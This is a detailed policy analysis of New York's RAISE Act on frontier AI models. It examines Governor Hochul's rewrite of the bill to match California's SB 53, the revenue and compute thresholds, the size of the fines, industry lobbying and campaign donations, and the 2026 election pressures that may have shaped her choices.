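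The AI Alliance knew about these limits and dismissed them as "untested concepts". Courts have long applied ideas like foreseeability and substantial cause in negligence cases, though not to AI models. But the third condition would have been harder on open developers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer block a suspicious user or repair a safeguard, as it could if it ran the model as an online service. The attorney general could have argued that keeping the weights private was itself a reasonable security measure, so a dangerous enough model might have been legal to offer as a service but illegal to publish. Supporters of the bill could accept that restriction on open models because the danger is greater.

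The investors' claim that the bill would burden "individual developers and smaller teams" is much weaker, because they do not spend $100 million on training. The bill could have affected them only indirectly, most credibly by leading a large developer to stop publishing its models, which would have hurt New York startups.

The rewrite dropped the three conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the amended law uses California's broader wording, which requires only that a developer's model "materially contribute" to the harm. This matters less than it would have in June, because the definition now determines what developers must plan for and report, not what they may release. Open developers benefited more from the removal of the ban than they would have from keeping the conditions.

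In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul also promised that when an outsider had modified a model, the developer's incident report could "describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". The reporting section of the amending bill, in the Assembly version that the New York State Senate published, contains no such clause, though nothing in it stops a developer from describing those limitations.

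The AI Alliance had called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations arbitrary, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Hochul's amendments kept it anyway, because SB 53 uses the same number. They even removed the June bill's separate requirement that such a model cost more than $100 million to train.

### Who each threshold covers

Opponents often said the bill would apply to startups. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page urging readers to ask Hochul for a veto, said the $100 million threshold counted a company's lifetime spending, including all the research behind a model, "so every startup will eventually be covered".

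That misdescribes the bill that passed. In the New York State Senate's text, "compute cost" meant only the computing used in a model's final training run, priced at average cloud rates. It excluded salaries, failed experiments and earlier test runs. Only spending on frontier models, which normally had to cost more than $100 million each, counted toward the total. The campaign was right that the total never reset. A company that only distilled other developers' frontier models, at just over $5 million each, would have crossed the threshold after distilling about 20.

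*RTFB the RAISE Act* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a clause-by-clause reading by a supporter of the bill, disputed a similar claim from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. One of the Chamber's staff had called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", though the trade groups' letter, which the Chamber also signed, put the number at just over 2,000. Mowshowitz replied that none of them would have to do anything. He expected about six American companies to be training frontier models by 2029, with perhaps six more making expensive distilled ones. He got those numbers by asking an OpenAI model, so they are only a rough guess, but they are far closer to the bill's likely reach than 9,000.

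Senator Gounardes's office made the same point when the bill passed the State Senate, saying that the bill covered only the largest companies and would not stifle innovation (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*).

Hochul's revenue test changed which of those companies had to meet which requirements. The developers in this table are hypothetical, and all use or offer their models in New York.

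| Developer | June bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| New laboratory that has spent $1 billion training general-purpose frontier models and has no revenue | All duties | Basic model reports, incident reports and a rule against false statements; the attorney general cannot fine it |
| The same laboratory, owned by a company with $5 billion in revenue | All duties | All duties, because affiliates' revenue counts |
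| Company with $20 billion in revenue whose one general-purpose model took more than 10²⁶ operations but cost $80 million to train | None | All duties |
| Trading firm with $2 billion in revenue that spent $150 million and more than 10²⁶ operations on a model built only to predict prices | All duties | None, because the model is not general-purpose |
| Startup selling an app built on another company's model | None | None |

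The laboratory in the first row gained most from the change. If it sold nothing, it could keep training larger models for years without being required to publish a safety plan. Even after its sales grew, the full duties would be delayed because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A laboratory that first earned $500 million in 2027 would not be subject to them until 2028.

The economic argument for the revenue test is that a young company has few lawyers, and New York wants it to survive long enough to hire people. But a laboratory able to spend $1 billion on computing can afford to write a safety plan, and the risk from a model depends on what it can do, not on how much its developer earns. The test makes sense as a way to match California or help new competitors, but it is harder to defend as a way to find the developers whose models could do the most damage.

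The third row shows the opposite effect. As computing gets cheaper, a model can pass 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million, and the June bill would not have covered it. The amended law closes this loophole, which one of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out in a comment on the post. These differences are why published accounts can disagree about which law is broader. WSKG described California's law as covering fewer developers, while Gluck thought it might cover more. Both can be right, since California's law places lighter requirements on well-funded laboratories with little revenue but has basic duties for every frontier developer.

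### The fines as a cost of doing business

Hochul's version begins to impose the full duties on companies at $500 million in revenue. For a company of that size, her changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, or from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent. The maximum for repeat violations fell from 6 percent to 0.6 percent.

These are the highest shares of revenue that any company above Hochul's threshold could face for a single violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine for a first violation would have been 0.1 percent of revenue under the June bill and 0.01 percent under Hochul's version. Berman and Oberfield called the stakes under the final version modest, but they would also have been modest for large developers under the June bill.

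The June fines would have been a heavier burden for a laboratory without revenue. They came to 10 percent of the $100 million in training costs that made it a large developer for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. Those percentages are close to the ones in SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Gluck, that bill would have set fines at up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost, or 30 percent for repeat violations. New York's sponsors instead used flat amounts, which became less of a burden as a developer grew. The trade groups complained in their letter that fines rose with computing costs and the number of employees, but the bill that passed had no such formula.

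The court order was a more serious threat than the fines. If a judge had delayed a major model by even a month, a large developer could have lost far more than $10 million in sales while its rivals moved ahead. Companies worried about New York's bill would therefore have objected mainly to the release ban and the power to enforce it. Hochul could have met that concern by removing those two provisions and leaving the fines alone. She cut the fines as well, which makes sense if she wanted to match California's, but much less if she was trying to fix what was most likely to drive companies away.

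### Would leaving New York have helped?

The June bill applied to any frontier model that a company developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and the amended law kept that clause unchanged. The bill would have covered a San Francisco developer that offered its model to New Yorkers, just as it would have covered one with headquarters in Manhattan. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have been covered as long as New Yorkers could use its model.

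The trade groups complained in their letter that the bill would regulate developers "irrespective of their physical location or direct business ties to New York". They exaggerated, since the bill did not cover models with no connection to New York, but they were right that being located elsewhere would not by itself exempt a developer. This undercuts the warning that companies would leave New York to escape the law.

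If companies chose locations by the strictness of AI safety rules, copying California's SB 53 would still leave New York stricter than any state with no such law. A governor who believed they did would have had reason to veto the bill. Copying California could at most stop New York from losing companies to California, which is a much smaller worry.

A company could avoid the law by keeping its model out of New York entirely. The AI Alliance predicted that open developers would forbid New York companies from using their models, and the trade groups warned that companies "may hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools here". Withdrawal is a more coherent threat than relocation, but it would mean giving up customers in one of the country's largest markets, including much of its financial industry, to avoid writing a plan that California also required. Only the release ban could plausibly have made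 that worthwhile, and only for a developer that feared its model might fail the test. Open developers had the most reason to consider withdrawing, because they often earn nothing directly from the people who download their models.

Location could have mattered for a company that used a model only in-house, such as the trading firm in the table. The June bill counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, and its definition of a frontier model did not require the model to be general-purpose. Such a firm could have avoided the bill by training and running its model in New Jersey and keeping it out of its New York office. New York has many trading firms, so a governor might reasonably have cared about this. But no industry letter raised the problem, and adding the words "general-purpose" to the definition would have solved it.

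Bores answered the relocation argument by pointing to two earlier New York measures. The state imposed cybersecurity rules on financial companies in 2017, and in 2019 it passed the SHIELD Act, which requires any business holding New Yorkers' private data to protect it. "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware," Bores wrote. The SHIELD Act is a good comparison because, like the frontier AI law, it applies based on where a company's customers are, not where its offices are. But neither measure let the state stop a company from launching a product, so they offer more reassurance about safety plans and incident reports than about the release ban.

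The investors' worry makes more sense if it is about New York's reputation. Founders rarely read the scope clause of a bill that doesn't apply to them, but they may notice that New York has gone further than California and wonder what its legislators will regulate next. Hochul could have thought this worth preventing even if the bill itself would have driven nobody away. But the letters that warned about New York's reputation also helped damage it by telling founders that the bill covered them when it did not.

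### What investment figures and securities filings can show

Even a large change in hiring, office leases or venture funding would be weak evidence about the June bill's economic effects, because its text was in force for only eight days in March 2026, when everyone knew its replacement was coming. Venture funding in later years could be compared with the state comptroller's figure, cited in Miller's op-ed, of $28.5 billion for New York City startups in 2024, before the legislature voted on the bill. But if AI investment in New York grew in 2026, it grew while investors expected Hochul's weaker version, and her supporters might cite that growth as readily as her critics.

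California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, so hiring and funding there could eventually show whether a disclosure law discourages investment, but not what a release ban would do. The effect of either law would also be hard to separate from that of the AI boom, and so few companies are covered that one large lease could change a state's total.

The most informative period would be 12 June to 9 December 2025, when the strict bill had passed and nobody outside the governor's office could be sure what she would do. A developer that took the threat seriously had a reason to delay a New York lease or hire elsewhere. A slowdown in New York leasing or hiring would support the industry's case only if it appeared among the handful of developers the bill covered and reversed after the December deal. A general dip in startup funding would not be enough evidence, because interest rates or a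 few large deals elsewhere could cause one.

Securities filings offer more direct evidence, but of a narrower point. When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, it named the RAISE Act, California's law and the European Union's AI Act among the regulatory risks facing its AI subsidiary xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Wimbish reported in *The American Prospect* that "some" AI executives had added such warnings to their filings, but gave only SpaceX as an example.

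Companies list many risks in these documents because investors can sue over one that was left out. The warning therefore shows that SpaceX's lawyers thought the law could matter, not that the company reduced its spending in New York. It came two months after Hochul signed the amended version, so the changes had not been enough for SpaceX to stop listing the law as a risk. SpaceX's Texas headquarters also had not exempted xAI's models from New York's law.

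## The case that industry pressure and donations moved the governor

The economic argument doesn't explain all of Hochul's rewrite, because she could have addressed companies' worries about the release ban without also cutting the fines. Her critics attribute the rest to her donors' influence. Shortly after the redline, Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that two opponents of the bill had recently held fundraisers for her. One was Ron Conway, the San Francisco investor who had signed the May letter to legislators. The other was Tech:NYC, which was telling reporters that the RAISE Act should look more like California's law, a change very close to what Hochul proposed.

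San Francisco Public Press (2026), citing the New York Times, adds that Hochul traveled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Conway and from Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels. Dayen may have meant this event or a different one. Neither account gives the amount raised.

The bill's sponsors blamed the industry too. Gounardes told the Public Press that during the talks "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community", meaning venture capitalists, and he singled out Andreessen Horowitz. During the talks, he wrote on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies" who wanted Trump to block state laws, Fox News reported. Axios reported that technology lobbyists, arguing that companies needed uniform rules, had negotiated the changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53.

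That last account describes persuasion, which is a normal part of lobbying. The critics allege something worse, that Hochul weakened a safety law because she wanted money from its opponents. There is plenty of evidence that companies lobbied hard and got much of what they wanted. The evidence about donations is thinner, and much of it suggests that they didn't influence her.

### What opponents spent on lobbying and advertising

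The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most visible campaign. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that by early October 2025 the network had spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in New York.

State records showed that the network had contracts with lobbying firms worth more than $250,000. One firm, J Strategies, promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organizing online petitions. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, which were shown more than 6 million times. It spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook advertisements between June and early August. Some of these gave readers a form letter to send to the governor's office.

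These amounts add up to more than $350,000, so Transformer's total is conservative, perhaps because the lobbying contracts paid for some of the advertising. The network did not spend all of this money against the RAISE Act, since it also opposed other New York bills. The Public Press seems to date more than $100,000 of the network's digital advertising to the last weeks before Hochul's decision, but Transformer's figures cover the summer and early fall. Dayen reports that in December the network was sending New Yorkers text messages opposing the bill.

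The AI Alliance joined in late, with advertisements that began on 23 November under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Using Meta's public advertising records, Field (2025) reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for The Verge, that the advertisements cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

The Alliance's members include Meta, IBM and Intel, as well as New York University and Cornell, which both belong to Empire AI. Field asked nine member universities whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it gave no comment before publication. A university can join a research alliance without approving its advertisements, so the overlap doesn't show that NYU or Cornell wanted a weaker law, or that Empire AI helped the campaign reach the governor.

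The largest companies lobbied under their own names. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. A second Bloomberg Government article, *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), used state lobbying data to show that a handful of large technology companies had raised their spending on AI policy in New York since 2023. Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025. But a company that lobbies on a bill isn't necessarily trying to defeat it. According to the Public Press, Anthropic was the only major AI developer that had publicly supported SB 53.

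For most of this period the opponents wanted a veto. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) described Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator as backing a "lobbying blitz" for one in August. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that the American Innovators Network and NetChoice, a technology trade group, were still pressing Hochul to reject the bill in November. She signed it, so the groups that spent the most on public campaigning did not get the veto they had asked for. In the fall, Tech:NYC asked for New York to copy California.

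The veto campaign could still have helped Tech:NYC. When some companies demand that a governor veto a bill, a trade group that only asks her to copy another Democratic state's law looks moderate. One of Lapowsky's sources also thought there was little difference between vetoing the bill and signing Hochul's version, because large developers already had to obey the same rules in California. On that view, the opponents got most of the benefit of a veto. New York's copy would mainly have added a second attorney general able to punish violations.

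Supporters of the bill were at least as vocal in public as its opponents. The Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 of them in support. Field reported that more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign it unchanged. Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies tried to stop his bill to protect children online two years earlier. He got those protections enacted while Hochul was governor, so the comparison is less discouraging than he made it sound.

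### Who the AI donors were

Most public information about Hochul's AI donors comes from LittleSis (2026), a watchdog group that traces political money. It analyzed the filing that covers 12 July 2025 to 11 January 2026, when Hochul raised $5.3 million in new donations. LittleSis found that at least $270,500 (5.1 percent of the total) came from 27 technology donors, including $202,000 (3.8 percent of the total) from 17 donors with ties to AI.

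Technology was only the fourth-largest industry in the filing, behind real estate (about $668,000), entertainment (more than $445,000) and finance (about $404,000). LittleSis called the AI donations "huge amounts", which they may be compared with what AI donors had given before.

Who the donors were matters more than the total they gave, because most of the AI donors whom LittleSis lists were likely to want the stronger bill. They work on AI safety or have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave the $18,000 maximum. So did Blake Borgeson, who is affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations to warn that advanced AI could be disastrous. Tyler Tracy, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, gave $10,000.

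They also had a reason to give to Hochul in particular. On 3 October, Bores himself co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant with Jack O'Donnell, a Buffalo lobbyist. It raised nearly $250,000, according to the New York Times. LittleSis thinks O'Donnell steered many of the AI gifts. It could identify only $202,000 of AI money, so it assumes it missed some guests.

The table groups the gifts itemized by LittleSis according to the donor's likely position on the RAISE Act. The grouping is based on jobs and affiliations, because LittleSis does not report most of these donors' views on the bill.

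| Donors | Likely position | Number | Amount | Share of the $5.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with ties to AI safety or effective altruism, outside the AI companies | For the stronger bill | 11 | $149,000 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic employees | Probably for the stronger bill | 3 | $46,000 | 0.9% |
| Staff of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and Meta itself | Probably for a weaker bill | 6 | $40,500 | 0.8% |
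| Other AI and data center businesses | Unclear | 3 | $15,000 | 0.3% |
| All itemized technology gifts | | 23 | $250,500 | 4.7% |

The third row counts donations broadly, which favors the critics' case. It includes $5,000 each from Chris Lehane and Ann O'Leary, who run OpenAI's policy work, and $5,000 from Meta, the most a corporation may give. It also includes $7,500 from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, though there is no public sign that his gift was related to this bill.

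The Anthropic row is the hardest to classify because the bill would have regulated the donors' employer. One of the three donors, Evan Hubinger, leads a team that stress-tests the company's alignment methods, and another, Daniel Ziegler, has described an interest in effective altruism. LittleSis has no similar information about the third, Steven Bills. If all three wanted a weaker law, the industry side would have given $86,500, still well below the $149,000 from safety donors outside Anthropic.

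LittleSis's itemized gifts don't match its stated totals. It lists $220,000 in AI gifts from 19 donors but gives the total as $202,000 from 17. It lists $250,500 in technology gifts from 23 donors but gives the total as $270,500 from 27. The technology shortfall could mean that LittleSis left some donors off its list, but the AI excess must be an error, either in the count or in who belongs on the list. If the whole missing $20,000 came from opponents of the bill, their total would be $60,500, or 1.1 percent of what Hochul raised.

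State records can confirm how much a donor gave but often not the donor's industry. Transparency USA's *Contribution Details* reproduces the record of an $8,000 gift to Hochul from November 2025, which includes the donor's name and city but leaves employer and occupation blank. Researchers have to work out who each donor is, and they can easily miss a spouse or a retired executive.

Hochul had little need for this money. She had $20,178,331 in mid-January, according to City & State's *2026 New York state elections* (2026), and her only Democratic challenger, Lieutenant Governor Antonio Delgado, had $1.1 million. The opponents' $40,500 was about 0.2 percent of her cash, and the total from Bores's fundraiser was 1.2 percent. A single donor also matters less than in her first campaign because the individual limit has fallen from $69,000 to $18,000, according to City & State's *Hochul has $20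 million war chest as she campaigns for reelection* (2026).

Another group of donors gave almost the same amount and did better. LittleSis, citing New York Focus, notes that Hochul raised more than $243,000 from Broadway producers and then proposed adding $150 million to a tax credit for theater. That sequence doesn't prove that donations work, since nearly $250,000 from Bores's guests was followed by a redline that struck out his entire bill. Perhaps the guests got something less visible, such as protection from a veto, but the same could be said of almost any outcome. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that a donation influenced a decision.

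### Money and meetings that the public can't see

The itemized gifts don't settle the question, because opponents of the bill could have helped Hochul in ways that LittleSis couldn't trace. Its researchers identified donors for 66.3 percent of the money in the filing, leaving about $1.8 million from people they did not match to an industry. Dayen calls Conway a recent donor to Hochul's campaign, but Conway is not on LittleSis's list. He may have given less than $5,000 (LittleSis reviewed every donor who gave at least that much), given to another committee, or only asked others to give.

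Hosting a fundraiser is even harder to trace than writing a check. New York's new public financing program would have required Hochul to report who hosted her fundraisers and which gifts came from each one. She declined to join it, and her campaign said the state could better spend the money on making life affordable. Bragg and Garber (2026), in *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds*, noted that the decision also kept her hosts private. Outside the program, a host's name appears only if the host pays for part of the event, such as the catering.

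*As She Raises Millions, Hochul Isn't Saying Who She's Meeting With* (Bragg, 2026) looks at who paid such expenses in the six months that included the redline. It lists a contractor, two lobbyists and the betting company FanDuel, among others, but neither Conway nor Tech:NYC. So the official record that should show the San Francisco fundraising may omit it, and the public knows of it only through reporters.

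No public record would show whether Hochul met alone with Conway or Samuels, or privately with the bill's supporters, in the fall of 2025. As of January 2026, the latest meeting logs her office had released were from September 2024, and they listed 48 unexplained "private events" that month. The office also refused to release her working calendar, although it had released those of other officials, including Delgado's.

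The biggest gap is in donations to the state party. *Hochul Raises $12M for Campaign, Dem Committee* (Russell, 2026) reports, using her campaign's figures, that Hochul raised $5.45 million for her own campaign and $6.5 million for the New York State Democratic Party in the January filing period. A donor can give the party up to $138,600, nearly eight times the limit for a candidate. Two donations of that size would exceed the combined contributions of everyone at Bores's fundraiser. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group told Newsday that the party limit was the highest of its kind in the country.

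The New York State Democratic Committee (2025) filed one donor disclosure in Virginia that does list employers, covering 1 January to 7 October 2025. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber, which is an AI Alliance member, gave $20,000 in February, four months before the RAISE Act passed. The media executive Barry Diller gave $62,000 in July. The filing lists no gifts from Conway, Google, Andreessen Horowitz or OpenAI's Greg Brockman. This is modest evidence that the party was not secretly taking large sums from the AI industry, but the filing ends two months before the redline, so it misses the weeks when, according to Dayen, the industry fundraisers took place.

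The Public Press was probably wrong to write that Leading the Future had donated to Hochul's campaign. Super PACs cannot give directly to candidates, as Bragg and Garber note about a different group, and LittleSis lists no such gift. The Public Press describes Conway as a principal backer of the super PAC, and may have treated help from Conway as a gift from the super PAC.

### What donors get for their money

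When Lapowsky asked Hochul's office about the accusation, spokesperson Kristin Devoe said that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judged all legislation on its merits. This denial is weak evidence because any governor's office would give it, true or not, though it would be stronger if the office had released the calendar.

Research on political donations, mostly in Congress, supports neither the denial that they influence politicians nor the cruder accusation that they simply buy decisions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions changed how members of Congress voted. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. A legislator's party, views and constituents explained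 votes much better. Donors and politicians often agree before any donation is made, which makes donations look more influential than they are.

The evidence that money buys access is much stronger. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) reports an experiment in which a liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members who had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly told some offices that the visitors were donors and others only that they were local constituents. Members of Congress and their most senior staff were three to four times as likely to make time for the visitors when they knew they were donors. Because the offices were assigned at random, differences in the visitors' arguments or political connections can't explain the result.

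LittleSis quotes John Catsimatidis, a billionaire who donates to Hochul, explaining at one of her fundraisers in 2021 why people hold such events: "When they call, they want their phone calls returned."

Donors may well have more influence over a redline than over a vote in Congress, though. Members vote in public and usually with their party, whereas Hochul's staff wrote the redline in private and she alone decided whether to send it. The weak results for congressional votes are therefore less reassuring in her case.

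Access through fundraising probably mattered less for Tech:NYC than for Conway. Samuels had worked with the governor's office on Empire AI since 2024 and had little need of a fundraiser to reach it. Conway was a Californian with no comparable role in Albany. A trip on which he helped Hochul raise money would have given him a chance to make his case while she was deciding. He could have made it in a few sentences, since a Democratic governor had already signed California's law. A fundraiser could plausibly affect a bill this way without any bargain or large sum, but no one has reported what Conway said to her.

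Supporters of the bill also had access to Hochul. Bores co-hosted an event for her two months before the redline, and he and Gounardes negotiated directly with her office. Donors' access could therefore have decided the matter only if the investors used theirs more effectively than the bill's supporters did.

### Did Hochul follow the lobbyists' requests?

If Hochul was doing Tech:NYC a favor, she seems to have done more than it asked. Lapowsky's sources said that in talks with lawmakers, the trade association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that the redline did not reflect those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment to Lapowsky.

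This seems to contradict Samuels, who was publicly recommending California's law and told WSHU (2025) that copying it would create "a de facto national standard". Both accounts can be right, because a trade group can like certain definitions in one bill and still prefer, if it has to choose, that two states use the same text. Lapowsky's sources, who wanted the stronger bill, also had a reason to present Hochul as more extreme than the industry.

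If the sources are right, Tech:NYC's lobbyists did not dictate the amendments in the redline. Hochul's staff may have pleased other companies with different preferences. They may also have replaced the whole bill with California's law because using a text that had already been negotiated was easy to defend and took less work than choosing between two texts clause by clause. Or they may have mainly wanted to match California.

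Her earlier record also complicates the accusation. In August 2025, before either of the reported AI fundraisers, Bloomberg Law wrote that Hochul had blocked the legislature's past efforts to restrict AI. Conway and Tech:NYC may have raised money for her because they already expected her to be sympathetic. LittleSis suggests that her donors in general had another ordinary motive, to back the likely winner.

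### Did she wait in order to raise money from both sides?

Dayen's unnamed sources instead suggested that Hochul let the bill linger so that she could "extract as much as possible from both sides". This accusation fits the donations better than the claim that the industry bought her. Supporters of the bill raised money for her in October and opponents did so later in the fall, when both could still hope for a favorable decision.

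However, it explains little about what she decided. A governor who only wanted to keep both sides paying could have signed the June bill, vetoed it or rewritten it in December, and kept the money in each case. If she had sided with whoever gave more, the traceable gifts suggest that Bores's side should have won. Dayen's conclusion that she took both sides' money and then sided with the technology companies therefore requires another explanation for her choice.

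Waiting let Hochul see what Newsom would sign in California, so the delay does not need a financial explanation either. She may have noticed that an undecided bill was good for fundraising, but that would have been a good reason to hold it only if the two fundraisers together had raised far more than anyone has reported.

Testing the claim properly requires knowing when her office began planning the redline. If staff chose California's text before the 3 October fundraiser, she took the supporters' money while preparing to disappoint them. That would look bad, but it would rule out the San Francisco trip as the cause. If they chose it only after that trip, the critics' case would be much stronger. Either order is possible, because Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, four days before Bores's event.

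### The redline as an opening bid

Some of the distance between the redline and the June bill may have been a bargaining tactic. A governor who expects to meet legislators partway has a reason to propose less than she would accept. If so, reporters who treated the redline as a statement of what Hochul or her donors wanted were mistaken, and the final deal would be a better guide.

The people negotiating with Hochul did not see it that way at first. "The message has been very clear: Take it or leave it," one source told Lapowsky, and City & State reported that Hochul initially treated the proposal as her best offer. But negotiators often call a first offer final, and Hochul gave ground within ten days. She accepted the 72-hour deadline, the new office, and small wording changes that could matter in court. The deal requires a developer's safety plan to describe its measures in "detail" and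 to explain how the developer will "handle" risks, while California's law requires only an explanation of how the developer will "approach" them.

These concessions are evidence against the view that the companies were in charge. A governor following the industry's instructions would have had no obvious reason to agree to an office that large developers must pay for, particularly when the legislature had little hope of overriding a veto. Bores took the result as proof that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety, as some in industry were trying to claim".

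The terms Hochul refused to trade are more informative than the ones she conceded. Gounardes told the Public Press that her office had insisted on using California's law as the model, and that the sponsors could not persuade her staff otherwise. The revenue threshold and the $1 million fine for a first violation stayed the same, and the release ban was not restored. The Public Press estimates that the provisions New York took from California were still about 95 percent the same as the original.

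The opening-bid reading explains the deadline, the office and the higher fine for repeat violations, all of which Hochul could add to California's law without dismantling it. It doesn't explain why she chose that law as the base. The companies had asked for that base, and they kept it. But they had also given her a public argument for it, that two large states should have the same rules, and a governor who believed that argument would have kept the same provisions.

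## The case that the 2026 election shaped her choice

A super PAC can influence a governor by threatening to spend against her, and that threat is central to the electoral explanation of the rewrite. On this account, Hochul wanted to run for re-election in November 2026 as the governor who had signed an AI safety law, but she did not want rich technology investors to pay for advertisements attacking her. Copying California's law let her sign a bill called the RAISE Act without the parts its opponents disliked most. This explanation is more convincing if she felt vulnerable in December 2025.

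### The race when she sent the redline

Hochul had one challenger on her left and two Republicans competing to face her. Her lieutenant governor, Antonio Delgado, had entered the Democratic primary in June 2025, promising higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and broad protections for immigrants (City & State, *Antonio Delgado ends his campaign for governor*, 2026). Representative Elise Stefanik, a close ally of President Trump, led the Republican field. Nassau County Executive Bruce Blakeman, another Trump ally, joined the race on 9 December, the day of the redline (Izaguirre and Marcelo, *Long Island's Bruce Blakeman is running for governor*, 2025).

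The best snapshot is Siena Research Institute's *Hochul Holds 19-Point Lead Over Stefanik & Leads Blakeman by 25 Points* (2025), a poll of 801 registered voters taken from 8 to 12 December. The table also includes the institute's polls from the months before and after. All figures are percentages, with Hochul's first.

| | November 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochul against Stefanik | 52–32 | 49–30 | Stefanik had withdrawn |
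| Hochul against Blakeman | Not yet a candidate | 50–25 | 54–28 |
| Hochul against Delgado, Democrats only | 56–16 | 56–13 | 64–11 |
| Favorable and unfavorable views of Hochul | 43–45 | 43–41 | 49–40 |

In the December poll, only 37 percent of voters wanted to re-elect Hochul, while 50 percent preferred "someone else". But many of the latter were Democrats or leaned Democratic. When Siena Research Institute (2025) asked the same question in November, 30 percent of those who wanted someone else wanted another Democrat, or about 14 percent of all voters. Few of them were likely to choose a Trump ally like Stefanik. She would have needed almost every undecided voter to catch Hochul in December.

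Stefanik left the race on 19 December, the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act. She said a long primary would waste resources in a difficult state (CBS News, *Stefanik exits New York governor's race after Trump stays neutral*). Trump endorsed Blakeman the next day (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Races to Back Blakeman for NY Governor After Stefanik Exit*, 2025). Hochul therefore wrote the redline and negotiated the deal while Stefanik was still her most likely opponent.

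Delgado suspended his campaign on 10 February 2026. He had failed to win the 25 percent of the vote at the state Democratic convention that would have put him on the primary ballot, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Lt. Gov. Delgado Suspends Bid for Governor Against Hochul* (2026). New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known politicians on the party's left, had already endorsed Hochul.

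### What each pressure favored

Delgado's challenge gave Hochul a reason to sign the June bill unchanged, because weakening it would let him accuse her of giving in to technology billionaires. But she led him by 43 points among Democrats, so she could withstand the accusation, and City & State's summary of his platform doesn't mention AI. A candidate worried about the primary would not have proposed the redline, which suggests that Hochul was not very worried.

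The general election gave her some reason to soften the bill. Voters doubted her most on the cost of living. In the December poll, 37 percent expected her to succeed in making New York more affordable and 40 percent did not. Given that weakness, she would not have wanted business groups to accuse her of signing a law that destroyed jobs. Still, Stefanik did worse on the same question, and a rule for perhaps half a dozen AI developers was unlikely to become an issue in a statewide campaign about prices.

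Hochul's reputation as a centrist fits what she did, but it doesn't explain why her redline crossed out the whole text and started again from California's. She could also have taken a middle position by keeping the release ban and cutting the fines, or by keeping the fines and narrowing the ban.

Electoral motives explain why Hochul signed the bill better than they explain why she rewrote it. A veto would have angered Democratic legislators and given both Delgado and Bores something to campaign on, while few Republican voters would have rewarded her for it. But once she had decided to sign a bill, ordinary electoral pressure did not require a particular threshold or fine. The case that the election caused her to weaken the bill therefore depends heavily on the super PAC.

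### The argument that a super PAC scared her

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). On 17 November, news broke that the network had chosen Bores as its first target. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, congratulated him the same day.

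In the week of the redline, Think Big, the network's affiliate for Democratic races, began running an advertisement against Bores. According to Axios, the group claimed that the RAISE Act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs". The congressional primary was still more than six months away, and few voters would remember an advertisement that long. Lapowsky suggested that the network might also have been trying to influence Hochul's decision on the bill.

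Bores thought so too. "My reaction was, 'Oh, this is a message to the governor,'" he told Rolling Stone, in remarks that Fox News quoted. He said the network wanted Hochul to be "intimidated by the idea they might target her next." On this theory, Hochul saw the campaign against a legislator who had defied the industry, imagined a larger one in her own race, and offered the industry a law it could accept.

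Adam Kovacevich, an opponent of the bill, has described the same mechanism. He runs the Chamber of Progress, the trade group whose staff member called the RAISE Act an eviction notice for startups. He told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians", and that Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. He was speaking in June 2026 about the network's general strategy, so his comment supports the claim that the network wanted to frighten politicians but doesn't show that it frightened Hochul.

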